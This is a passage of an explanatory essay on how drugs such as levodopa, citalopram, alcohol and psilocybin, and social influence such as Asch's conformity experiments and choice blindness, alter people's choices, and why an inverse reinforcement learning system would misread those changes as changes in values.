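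A change in beliefs is harder to rule out. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people spare strangers partly because they don't know how badly a shock hurts someone else and would rather err on the side of caution. Levodopa may make them feel more certain, in which case they care about the stranger as much as before and only their beliefs about the stranger's pain have changed. Alternatively, people may be relieved to learn that the shocks will go to someone else, and levodopa may amplify this safety signal and make them pursue the money more eagerly. The choices alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

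Citalopram is the better candidate for a real change in values. A change in beliefs is a less plausible explanation for its effect, because people had just felt the shock themselves and the drug also raised the price of their own shocks. But each volunteer took only the drug or only the placebo, so the experiment shows a shift in the average price, not how far any one person's price moved.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

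No published study seems to have replicated the drug results, but the extra care for strangers, which levodopa removed, has been replicated without drugs. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports that, in an online version with imaginary shocks, people chose the less painful option 46% of the time for a stranger and 37% for themselves.

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, found the same extra care in 80 volunteers when the choices were about gaining money. It vanished when the volunteers had to accept more shocks to lose less money. Changing the wording of the stakes therefore had roughly the same effect on sober people as levodopa had on Crockett's volunteers. In a second study, Zhang and colleagues gave people a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding. It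 restored the extra care in choices about losses but had no effect on choices about gains. People on oxytocin were also more inclined to see the task as one of harming others, which statistically accounted for part of the change. The drug seems to alter how someone understands their situation, and a learner that treats κ as a fixed fact about a person would misread this as a change in how much they care.

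Related experiments support the citalopram result only loosely. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* reports that a dose of the drug made volunteers cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. It also isn't certain that a single dose raises serotonin as intended. According to *Serotonin depletion amplifies distinct human social emotions*, drugs of this type can lower serotonin in some parts of the brain when people take them only once. This makes the higher prices harder to explain but doesn't cast doubt on the prices themselves.

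The evidence on dopamine is more confusing. According to the review *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making*, levodopa made people more selfish with money in two experiments, which agrees with Crockett's finding. But in *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, 37 patients chose between rest and physical effort that earned credits for themselves or for someone else. They worked harder for themselves both on and off their medication, but the difference was smaller when they were on it. The results may not conflict, because these patients have a shortage of dopamine to begin with and effort is a different burden from pain. Still, knowing that someone has taken levodopa is not enough to predict how it will affect their kindness.

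### Learning, planning and haste

In many drug experiments, the volunteers' only task is to win money. We can safely assume they want money both on and off the drug, so if the drug changes their choices, it has probably changed how they pursue money.

Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, tested planning in 18 men. In each round a man chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own pair of further symbols 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time, and the symbols in either pair might pay out. Suppose he picks the left symbol, lands by chance on the right symbol's pair, and wins. He picks left again if he repeats what just paid off, but if he thinks ahead he switches to the right symbol, which usually leads to the pair that paid. On levodopa, 14 of the 18 men relied more on thinking ahead. How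 fast they learned and how randomly they chose did not measurably change.

Levodopa increased young healthy volunteers' preference for smaller rewards now over larger ones later (reviewed in De Micco, Russo and colleagues, 2018, *Impulse Control Behaviors in Parkinson's Disease*). So it does not make people more far-sighted in every sense. Someone can work out the consequences of an action carefully and still give the later ones little weight.

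Another possible effect is haste. Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023), in *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, set out to repeat an earlier finding that people learn better from rewards on levodopa than on haloperidol, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors. The original experiment had 13 people in each group. In the new one, 31 men took levodopa, haloperidol and a placebo on different days, and there was no credible difference in how well they learned. But both drugs seemed to lower the *decision threshold*, the amount of evidence in favour of an option that a person gathers before committing to it. (At low doses, haloperidol probably raises dopamine release too.)

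A lower threshold leads to quicker choices and more mistakes. The men picked the better symbol 87% of the time on the placebo and 84% on either drug, a difference too small to be reliable by itself. A learner with β fixed at 1 would convert these figures into preferences of 1.91 and about 1.67 units and infer that the men cared a little less about winning on the drugs. Response times can correct this mistake, but IRL methods that use only choices ignore them. Caring less about the difference between two options makes people choose less consistently and more slowly, while a lower threshold makes them choose less consistently but faster.

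Drugs can also change how readily people act. Guitart-Masip, Economides and colleagues (2013), in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, gave 90 volunteers a game in which they had to learn when to press a button and when to hold still. People find it hard to hold still for a reward. When they had to hold still to win £1, they did so 54% of the time on the placebo, 65% on levodopa and 43% on citalopram. With β at 1, these figures give preferences for holding still of 0.14, 0.61 and −0.29. The learner would infer that people on citalopram slightly prefer pressing the button even though it costs them money. Guitart-Masip and colleagues instead conclude that citalopram made people more inclined to act whatever was at stake, and that levodopa weakened the built-in tendency to act for rewards and hold still to avoid punishments. If Crockett's deciders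 had always needed to press a key to cause harm, this effect of citalopram would have biased the estimate of harm aversion.

Many people take such antidepressants for years, so the long-term effects matter more to a learner than those of a single dose. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 people took either escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, or a placebo for at least three weeks. The drug reduced reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly learned values drive people's choices. This is the β in the noisy-choice formula. As with the sedative, a learner that ignores the change does no harm if every preference shrinks by the same proportion. But a 2025 study, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, found that the drug specifically reduced learning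 from punishment, which would distort the balance between a person's preferences.

In *Levodopa does not affect expression of reinforcement learning in older adults* (2019), Grogan, Isotalus and colleagues had 31 people over 65 learn what various symbols were worth. A day later, the volunteers took levodopa or a placebo and chose between the symbols without feedback. Levodopa did not detectably change their accuracy or whether they relied more on past gains or past losses. This is some evidence that levodopa doesn't generally change how people act on values they have already learned, but these volunteers had learned the symbols poorly, which would make a small effect hard to detect.

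In social situations, behaviour also depends on what people believe about each other. Eisenegger, Pedroni and colleagues (2013), in *DAT1 Polymorphism Determines L-DOPA Effects on Learning about Others' Prosociality*, gave levodopa to healthy men playing a trust game, in a study of 200 volunteers. They found that the drug changed what the men learned about their partner's generosity, and that the effect depended on which variant of a dopamine-handling gene they carried. A man who comes to expect less from his partner will share less, however much he cares about fairness.

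A learner that models only reward can adjust only the reward function, so it represents a drug's effects on patience, beliefs or self-control as changes in values.

| What the drug changes | What the person does | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Takes £10 now instead of £20 next month | £20 is worth less to them than before |
| Foresight | Switches to the symbol that usually leads to the prize | They have come to like that symbol |
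| Decision threshold | Chooses faster and makes more mistakes | The difference between the options matters less |
| Readiness to act | Presses a button when waiting would pay | They enjoy pressing it |
| Beliefs about a partner | Shares less with someone they now distrust | They care less about that person |

One remedy is to measure the other components separately. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, lowered volunteers' serotonin through their diet and had them choose between an aggressive and a peaceful strategy in a conflict game. After each person had chosen, the researchers asked what they expected the opponent to do. They also measured mood and attitude to risk. They could then count how often people chose aggression when they expected it from their opponent, which happened more with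 low serotonin. This measures preference much more closely than the choice of strategy alone. A machine that learns from recorded behaviour usually can't ask people what they expected.

Patience may itself be a value, rather than part of how people pursue their values. Many people would say that how much they care about their future is one of their values, and if so, a drug that makes them impatient has changed their values. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, we can't separate a person's values from their way of pursuing them by observing behaviour alone.

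### Alcohol and aggression

Alcohol is the drug most likely to appear in an ordinary person's record, and researchers have studied its effect on aggression for decades. In one common laboratory game, volunteers set the strength of shocks or noise blasts for an opponent who has provoked them. In another, they can steal points from an opponent instead of earning their own. Denson, O'Dean and colleagues (2018) review this research in *Aggression in Women*. Two meta-analyses found that alcohol increased men's aggression by 0.49 and 0.50 standard deviations. A later meta-analysis of 12 experiments found an increase of 0.17 standard deviations for women (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.30).

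These shifts are modest, and most people in the two conditions behave much alike. If aggression follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average man who has been drinking is more aggressive than about 69% of sober men, and an effect of 0.17 means the average woman who has been drinking is more aggressive than about 57% of sober women.

According to *Alcohol and Sexual Assault*, drinking's effect on aggression seems to come mainly from the alcohol itself, not from the drinker's expectation that alcohol causes aggression. Researchers separate the two with a balanced placebo design, which has four groups: people who expect alcohol and get it, people who expect it but get a soft drink, people who get it without expecting it, and people who neither expect it nor get it.

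Alcohol does not affect everyone's aggression equally. In an experiment that Denson and colleagues describe, men and women played the points game all day, once after alcohol and once after a placebo. The people who were most aggressive on the placebo day became the most aggressive with alcohol. *Antisocial Personality Disorder, Alcohol, and Aggression* describes a similar comparison in which alcohol raised aggression only in people who were already aggressive on the placebo. Chance can't easily explain this increase, because people who score unusually high on one day tend to score closer to average on the next, so chance alone should have lowered the aggressive group's scores. In the same article, about four drinks greatly increased aggression in people with antisocial personality disorder and slightly reduced it in people without the disorder.

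This pattern fits an explanation called *alcohol myopia*, in which alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most conspicuous at the moment, usually the provocation. The person overlooks less obvious considerations, such as the risk of a fight or feeling ashamed the next day, but their values stay the same. Suppose someone values the satisfaction of hitting back after an insult at 2 units, and the danger and guilt at −3. With β at 1, they hit back 27% of the time when sober. If alcohol makes them notice only half of the danger and guilt, hitting back seems worth half a unit, and they do it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes full attention infers that they now like hitting people, much as IRL inferred that inattentive drivers like ice. Alcohol changes little for someone who gets no satisfaction from hitting back, because they have no urge to restrain.

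As the account would suggest, a meta-analysis of 14 studies of women found that alcohol increased aggression when provocation was intense, such as an insult or a shock, but not when it was mild, such as an upsetting story. The account has more trouble explaining the difference between the sexes. Denson and colleagues report that women expect more danger than men do from behaving aggressively, and that this fear is one of the main things restraining them. If alcohol pushed such fears out of mind, it should increase aggression more in women than in men, but the increase is smaller in women.

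A rival explanation is that alcohol impairs the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in self-control. Both explanations assume that the person's values stay the same, but they make different predictions. If the reason for restraint were more conspicuous than the insult, for example because a police officer was standing next to the drinker, narrowed attention should make the drinker calmer than a sober person. Weak self-control or a new taste for violence should not have this effect. A learner needs to distinguish the three explanations because they require different corrections to the choice model.

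### Compulsive gambling on Parkinson's drugs

The effects described so far last for hours, but Parkinson's patients take drugs that act on dopamine every day for years, and some of them begin to gamble compulsively or become preoccupied with sex. De Micco and colleagues put the lifetime prevalence of such behaviour at 6 to 9% among people with Parkinson's disease and 14% among those on dopamine treatment. Dopamine agonists, which imitate dopamine, raise the risk by a factor of 2 to 3.5. The rate is about 16 to 18% with the usual short-acting tablets and 5 to 7% with slow-release versions and skin patches.

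Some patients who take dopamine agonists for restless legs or a pituitary tumour also develop compulsive behaviours such as gambling. This points to the drugs as the cause, rather than the damage Parkinson's disease does to the same brain circuits. Most patients on the drugs never develop these behaviours. Younger patients, men and people with depression are at higher risk, and in small brain-imaging studies, patients who later became gamblers already differed from other patients before taking any medication. The drugs seem to bring out a tendency that some people already have, as alcohol does with aggression.

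A compulsive gambler on these drugs may want to gamble more, but there is a duller explanation. De Micco and colleagues report that dopamine drugs can strengthen learning from good outcomes and weaken learning from bad ones. Take a game that pays £1 with a probability of 40% and costs £1 otherwise, so that a player loses 20p per round on average. Suppose a player's expectation moves a small fraction of the way towards each result, and the drug halves that fraction after losses. The expectation settles where the upward and downward movements balance:

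0.4 × (1 − V) = 0.6 × ½ × (1 + V), which gives V ≈ 0.14

The player now expects to win 14p per round, so they keep playing for the money. A learner that assumes they know the odds must infer that they enjoy gambling enough to value it at more than 20p a round.

In other patients, the drug does seem to change desire. In a study of patients with compulsive sexual behaviour, levodopa increased the desire they reported on seeing erotic images. The new behaviour is not always selfish. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* describes patients who gave money away recklessly. It also summarises trials in healthy people, which had mixed results. In one trial, women taking the agonist pramipexole shared less with the people closest to them and more with distant acquaintances.

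Doctors usually respond to such behaviour by reducing or withdrawing the agonist. The behaviour often subsides, but not in every patient. De Micco and colleagues suggest that it may persist because the brain adapts to long periods of compulsive behaviour, which then becomes a habit. Brain responses can change back quickly in people without such a history. When patients with restless legs played a gambling game, a part of the brain that handles reward responded to expected winnings while they were taking an agonist, but not after they had stopped. So some patients' records contain a period of manipulated behaviour that clearly ends, while other patients continue the behaviour after stopping the drug that caused it.

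### Addiction

People with an addiction often carry on taking a drug while it ruins their health, finances and relationships. *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder* (Lim, Cardinal and colleagues, 2021) offers evidence that they may be worse at learning from bad outcomes, though the simplest reading for an IRL learner is that they don't mind the harm. In the study, 44 men addicted to cocaine and 41 men without an addiction learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to win 50p, or to avoid losing it. When money was at risk, the cocaine users picked the better symbol 54% of the time and the others 64%. An IRL learner with β set to 1 would infer preferences for the better symbol of 0.17 and 0.56, and conclude that losing 50p bothers cocaine users less than a third as much as it bothers the others.

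But the researchers had also asked everyone how likely they would be to pick up 50p from the floor. The cocaine users' average answer was 87 out of 100 and the other men's was 82, a difference that could easily be chance, so money apparently mattered as much to the cocaine users. When Lim and colleagues fitted a model with separate parameters for learning and motivation, the cocaine users learned more slowly from punishment, and what they had learned drove their choices less strongly. All the cocaine users had taken stimulants within about three days of the test, so the study can't separate the effects of addiction from those of recent use.

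In a second experiment, 36 people took pramipexole, the dopamine blocker amisulpride and a placebo on different days. Both drugs impaired learning from punishment in healthy volunteers but improved it in stimulant users. A learner that inferred a drug's effect in one group and used it to correct demonstrations from the other would therefore make its estimates worse.

Slow learning from punishment can explain why someone ignores a drug's harms, but not why the drug attracts them. Many neuroscientists distinguish *wanting*, the pull towards something, from *liking*, the pleasure it gives. According to a prominent theory of addiction, repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system respond increasingly strongly to the drug and anything associated with it, so wanting grows while liking stays the same or fades. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built an economic theory of addiction on a similar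 idea. Because IRL infers values from what people pursue, it would show the drug becoming steadily more valuable to the addict, even if every dose gave less pleasure than the last. Whether that result is wrong depends on whether a reward function is meant to represent what moves a person or what is good for them.

Craving also comes and goes within a day. Someone dependent on an opioid may offer far more for an extra dose just before their regular dose than just after it. A learner can fit both prices with a single reward function if it includes the hours since the last dose in its description of the state. That is the right way to model hunger, since people pay more for a sandwich before lunch than after it and nobody thinks their values have changed. Craving may be like hunger, or more like a temporary replacement of someone's values. This is the same dispute as in the comments on Armstrong's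 heroin model, and prices alone can't resolve it.

### Psilocybin

A single dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, wears off within hours, yet people often say that it permanently changed what they care about. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026) analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers received 25 mg, 10 mg or a placebo. On days 8 and 85, the volunteers rated how their values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased).

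| Reported change | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 items, day 8 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| All 50 items, day 85 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Concern for others, day 85 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Self-acceptance, day 85 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern with worldly achievement, day 85 | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Religiousness, day 85 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

People who took psilocybin reported more concern for others, more appreciation of life and a stronger search for meaning than the placebo group, and the difference had not faded after twelve weeks. Spirituality increased too, but religiousness didn't. The changes were larger in people who felt more unity and bliss during the session.

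Most volunteers could very likely tell whether they had received psilocybin. Many people have heard that it transforms lives, and over a third of the volunteers had taken it before, so some may have reported the changes they expected. The two doses produced much the same results. This would happen if expectation caused the changes, since 10 mg is enough for people to notice, but also if the smaller dose had the full effect.

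The questionnaire makes this problem worse because people rate their own change on it, with no measurement from before the session. The volunteers also took a standard personality test before and after, and the psilocybin groups did not differ from the placebo group in agreeableness, openness or any other trait. People who said they had become more concerned for others were apparently no more agreeable than before. This isn't a contradiction, because personality and values differ, but the only clear effects came from the measure most open to wishful answers. A test of mental flexibility on day 8 found no difference either.

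Other evidence on lasting change is weaker or mixed. *The phenomenology of psilocybin* (Metastasio, Prevete and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten people. All ten described lasting insights into their lives and values, but the researchers had advertised for people with a meaningful psilocybin experience. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon* (Evens, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 studies of psychedelics with 1,774 participants and found mixed changes in personality, values and attitudes between a day and a month after use.

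What people say about their values can also differ from what they do. *Acute effects of MDMA on trust, cooperative behaviour and empathy* reports that 25 volunteers on MDMA felt closer to others but were no more trusting or cooperative in games with real choices. In the studies that *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and "Entactogens"* reviews, neither MDMA nor psilocybin changed people's answers to moral dilemmas, although a higher dose of MDMA made men more generous. The psilocybin trial didn't test whether anyone gave up time or money for others, so a learner that watched the volunteers for those twelve weeks might have detected no change.

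If the changes are real, they are hard to describe in terms of sober values. The drug had long since left the volunteers' bodies by day 85, so in that sense the values they held then were sober. But they might not have held those values if they had never taken the drug, and waiting longer would not bring the earlier ones back.

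## Does social influence change what people value, or only what they do?

People can also change each other's behaviour without drugs. Suppose everyone in an office gives £10 a month to a donkey sanctuary, and a new employee starts giving too. She may not care about donkeys and give only to avoid looking mean. Psychologists call this *public compliance*, going along in public while disagreeing in private. She may instead take her colleagues' donations as evidence that the sanctuary does a lot of good, assuming that they have looked into it. Or she may have come to care about donkeys because people she likes care about them.

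An IRL system that observes only the payments infers in all three cases that helping donkeys is worth more to her than £10 a month. This is right only if she has come to care about donkeys. If she is complying, she values her colleagues' approval, and a machine that secretly donated more of her money would not win her any more of their approval. If she trusts their judgement, she wants to do good just as she did before she took the job, and only her beliefs about how to do it have changed. The three explanations predict different behaviour once her circumstances change.

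| Why she gives | What a learner should infer | If nobody can see whether she gives | If she learns that her colleagues never looked into the sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid disapproval | She values approval | Stops | Carries on |
| She trusts her colleagues' judgement | Her beliefs changed | Carries on | Stops |
| She has come to care about donkeys | Her values changed | Carries on | Carries on |

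Psychologists usually contrast compliance with *private acceptance*. *Socially Learned Attitude Change is not reduced in Medicated Patients with Schizophrenia* describes private acceptance as internalising other people's beliefs or preferences. This category is too broad for IRL, because a new belief and a new preference need different corrections.

### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the best-known experiments on conformity. For *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he sat a male student in a classroom with a group of other students, usually seven to nine. In each of 18 rounds, they looked at a line and called out in turn which of three other lines had the same length. The student answered second to last. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. Asch tested 123 students this way, while another 37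 wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's.

Students who judged the lines on their own were wrong 0.7% of the time, and those who heard the group give a wrong answer were wrong 36.8% of the time. When the group answered correctly, the students made only 3 errors in 738 answers, so they were not simply nervous or distracted. Their responses varied widely. Of the 123 students, 29 never gave a wrong answer and 6 gave one every time.

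If a learner treats each round as a choice between a right and a wrong answer and sets β to 1, it will infer that students prefer the right answer by 4.95 units when alone and by 0.54 units in a group. It would conclude that the group had made students almost indifferent to being right.

Asch's interviews afterwards don't support this. Many of the students who gave in cared a lot about being right and had decided that the group must be right. One, who was physically clumsy and expected to do badly in such tests, gave ten wrong answers. He assumed the others were correct, even though his own choice often still looked best to him. Other students could see that the group was wrong but followed it because they couldn't bear to stand out. Very few seemed unaware that they had given in. Doubt did not always lead to conformity. An 18-year-old thought the group was probably right, but he reported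 what he saw in all but one round because the experiment called for accurate answers.

### Answering in private

Asch also tried a version in which 14 students heard the group's answers but wrote down their own, and the error rate fell to 12.5%. The share of the original effect that this attributes to compliance depends on the scale. In percentage points, about two thirds of the effect comes from having to answer aloud and one third from hearing the group. In a learner's units of preference, about two thirds comes from hearing the group, which lowers the preference for the right answer by 3.0 units, and having to answer aloud lowers it by another 1.4. The written answers were not fully private, because all but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's.

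Later evidence suggests that privacy is an even weaker test. *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value* (Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell, 2011) cites an analysis of nearly 100 studies which found that people agreed with others as much when answering anonymously as when answering in public. People obey many social norms when nobody is around, so someone who continues a behaviour alone has not necessarily accepted it. But privacy matters in some situations. According to *Distinctive Roles of Medial Prefrontal Cortex Subregions in Strategic Conformity*, people conform more to their superiors in a hierarchy, especially when they believe those superiors can see their choices.

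Another way to separate information from social motives is to vary whether people believe their partner is human. The NOMIS Foundation's *Brain activity differentiates between types of social influence* describes a game in which a computer made all the partner's responses, but some players believed the partner was human. Players followed the partner more when they were unsure of their own answer, whether or not they thought it was human, which suggests they were using its answers as information. They also followed a partner who had followed them, but only if they thought it was human, so this effect seems to come from a social motive to reciprocate.

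### Paying for the right answer

If people know the right answer and follow the group only to fit in, paying them for correct answers should make them follow it less. If they think the group knows better, payment should make them follow it at least as much.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 202 people at the University of Bern, each sitting with five students secretly working for the researchers. Without payment, participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time when the group did. When each correct answer earned one Swiss franc, this fell to 25%. So some participants had been going along with answers they didn't believe. But a franc is a small reward, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors came from people who believed the group or people who would have needed more money to contradict it.

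Earlier results, which Franzen and Mader review, seem to conflict. In an experiment where 90 people identified suspects, payment roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. In another, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them choose that answer more often. Both results make sense if people follow a group partly for information, because they can earn more by relying on the group when they can't tell the answer themselves. In a third experiment, individual payment eliminated conformity, but only ten people were in the relevant condition.

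Payment works as a test only when a question has a right answer. A researcher can't offer a franc for the correct opinion on whether trade unions should have more power, or for the correct values.

### Political opinions

One of Asch's students, who had followed the group in every round, told the interviewer he didn't think he would have done so on a political question he felt differently about. Franzen and Mader's results give some reason to doubt this. Their participants judged lines and then answered five political questions aloud. Franzen and Mader randomly varied whether the rest of the group said yes or no to each question.

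| Should they have more power or freedom? | Said yes when the group said yes | Said yes when the group said no | Inferred preference for "yes", with β at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% | −0.99 or −3.48 |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% | 0.94 or −0.90 |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% | −0.24 or −2.75 |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% | 1.45 or −0.71 |
| Companies | 46% | 8% | −0.16 or −2.44 |

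A learner that watched only one kind of group would infer that these people support the unions, and one that watched only the other kind would infer that they oppose the unions.

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader consider strikingly close to the 33% error rate for lines. But the error rate measures how often people in a group depart from the correct answer, which they would almost always give alone, while the 38-point gap is between people whose groups pushed in opposite directions. If both groups had equally strong effects, each moved opinions by only about 19 points. Nobody answered the political questions alone, so we don't know what participants would have said without a group. Franzen and Mader also point out that participants may rarely have thought about such questions.

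In a 1955 experiment, 19% of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who first saw a group agree. Their answers were anonymous, so fear of embarrassment is a less likely explanation, but the experiment had only 90 participants.

*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018) compared a group's influence with that of written information. After discussing a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% of people changed their opinion, compared with 8% after reading information that contradicted their view. This suggests that facts alone don't explain the group's influence. But people in a discussion also hear arguments, ask questions and have their objections answered, so some of the 38% may have changed their minds for good reasons.

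### Faces, music and the brain

To test whether a group can change someone's tastes, researchers often ask people about faces or music. In the usual experiment, people rate photographs of faces. After each rating, they see an average that supposedly comes from a large group but that the researchers have made up. About half an hour later, the researchers unexpectedly ask them to rate all the faces again, without showing them the group's ratings.

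*Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity* (Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues, 2009) found that people's ratings moved towards the group's. When someone disagreed with the group, brain scans showed a response like a *prediction error*, the signal that occurs when a reward is better or worse than expected. The size of this response predicted how much people later conformed. Klucharev and colleagues concluded that people learn to agree with a group in much the same way they learn which actions earn rewards.

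Zaki and colleagues scanned people during the second rating instead, to see whether the faces had become more or less valuable to them. Fourteen men rated 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale. Among faces they had initially found equally attractive, their ratings rose by 0.10 points when other men had supposedly rated the face higher and fell by 0.33 when they had supposedly rated it lower. Two brain regions that respond to the value of things, the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, were more active for the faces that the others had supposedly rated higher. The same regions responded when the men won money in a separate game. Zaki and colleagues argue that people can change what they say to please others, but can't easily fake this brain activity, so the men's valuations must have changed.

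This is good evidence against pure compliance, though from a very small sample, and weaker evidence that values changed. A man who remembers that hundreds of others admired a face may expect to find it attractive, and the brain regions could be responding to that expectation. They may also respond to agreement itself. *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects* (Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues, 2010) found that when 28 adults learned that two expert reviewers shared their taste in music, activity rose in a part of the brain that also responded when they received something they valued.

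Another music study, which Zaki and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. Adolescents raised their ratings of songs after learning that the songs were popular, but activity rose in brain regions that the researchers associated with anxiety about rejection, not in the value regions. The adolescents re-rated each song within seconds of seeing its popularity, when the pressure to agree was probably strongest. The same small change in a rating may therefore come from compliance in one experiment and acceptance in another.

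Regression to the mean can look like conformity in these experiments. Very high ratings, like the high aggression scores in the alcohol experiments, tend to fall the second time anyway. Someone who gives a face the top rating can only see a group rating that is the same or lower, so this fall can look like a move towards the group. In *The need to control for regression to the mean*, the standard analysis found that people had "conformed" to group ratings they never saw. Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015), in *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, then compared 54 women, half of whom saw the group's ratings. Ratings appeared to move towards the group's in both halves, but significantly more among the women who had seen them, so social influence did change the ratings, but by less than the standard analysis suggests. Zaki and colleagues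 avoided most of this problem by comparing faces with similar first ratings.

### Is agreement rewarding?

If agreeing with others acts as a reward, anything that regularly accompanies agreement should become more attractive, as things that accompany money do. *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) tested this with 359 people in two studies. People gambled online in groups of three, each choosing between two abstract shapes. They then saw what the others had chosen and how much both shapes had paid, so the others' choices gave them no extra information about which shape had been better. The background colour showed whether they had won and whether the others had agreed with them.

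In the first study, people were more likely to stick with a losing shape if both of the others had chosen it than if neither had. They came to like the colours that accompanied winning, but not the colours that accompanied agreement. Mauter and Liljeholm compared three models of the choices. In one, people cared only about money. In another, agreement was an extra reward. In the third, which fitted best, people cared only about money but also tended to copy others.

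This adds a possibility to the donkey example. The new employee may give because everyone else does, without wanting approval, trusting anyone's judgement or caring about donkeys. The habit of copying would then belong in the choice model, and a learner that put it in the reward function would seek out agreement for people who don't especially enjoy it. But the experiment is a weak test of approval, because agreeing with two strangers about a shape may be too small a pleasure to make anyone like a colour. Disagreeing with close friends about something important is quite different.

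### How long the change lasts

A change that disappears after a few days affects a long record less than one that lasts. *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (2014), by Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Yu, reports that the effect of other people's opinions on face ratings lasts no more than three days. Chinese students rated 280 faces on an eight-point scale and saw what they believed was the average rating of 200 other students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*.

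A later paper, *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, interprets the three days of conformity as a short-lived change in private opinion, since people who were only complying would have had no reason to continue once the group's ratings were gone. The change may also have faded because the students forgot the ratings, as few people could remember for long what a group thought of 280 faces.

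A general norm is easier to remember. In *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money*, participants saw a group that was either cautious or willing to take risks when lives were at stake. They moved towards the group's attitude, and the effect was still there three days later. Mallinson and Hatemi cite a study in which people changed their political opinions after meeting a group that unanimously disagreed with them, and the change persisted. So three days is not a general limit on social influence. None of these experiments resembles years in a military unit or a religious community, where the influence is renewed every day.

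### Defending answers you never gave

Like Asch, a learner could ask people why they acted as they did, but their explanations are not always reliable. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking people to explain their choice, and people gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

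The same thing happens with moral views. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey that used a magic trick to reverse some of their answers. When people discussed their answers afterwards, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of the views they had just stated.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers on divisive issues before a Swedish general election, placing the voters in the opposing political camp. They asked the voters to explain the altered answers, then asked again how they intended to vote. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some changed their voting intentions. *Depolarizing American voters* found a similar effect in the United States, where false feedback made people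 see themselves, "at least momentarily", as more open to rival candidates. The researchers think that people infer their beliefs from their own answers.

The effect on votes is inconsistent. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. A trace of the original opinion therefore remained, and a learner that recorded confidence as well as answers might detect it.

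These experiments suggest that a learner may gain little by checking its conclusions with the person. Suppose it is 50% sure of a statement about someone's political views and asks them to confirm it. If they always accept a true statement but, like the Swedish voters, also accept at least 78% of false ones, their agreement raises the learner's confidence to 56% at most. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the voters thought they were looking at their own answers and would have been more suspicious of a machine's guess. But asking can also change how the person behaves. Someone who accepts a false description of their values and explains why it is true may then act on it, and the learner would treat this behaviour as confirmation.

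### The same person alone and in company

A learner that can't rely on people's explanations can compare how the same person acts in different company. If the new employee gives to the sanctuary only when her colleagues can see, she is probably complying. If she also gives in secret, she either trusts their judgement or has come to care about donkeys, unless she is copying them out of habit or imagining what they would think.

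Comparing how people respond to different groups or listeners can help separate some of these explanations. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a Bosnian version of Asch's experiment in which students conformed more to a majority from their own group than to a majority of outsiders. This difference is hard to explain if people use others' answers only as information, because outsiders can judge the length of a line equally well. In *Do we advise as one likes?*, people who had changed their advice to match one person's opinion were less likely to keep the changed advice when advising someone new than when advising the same person again, so their advice depended partly on who was listening.

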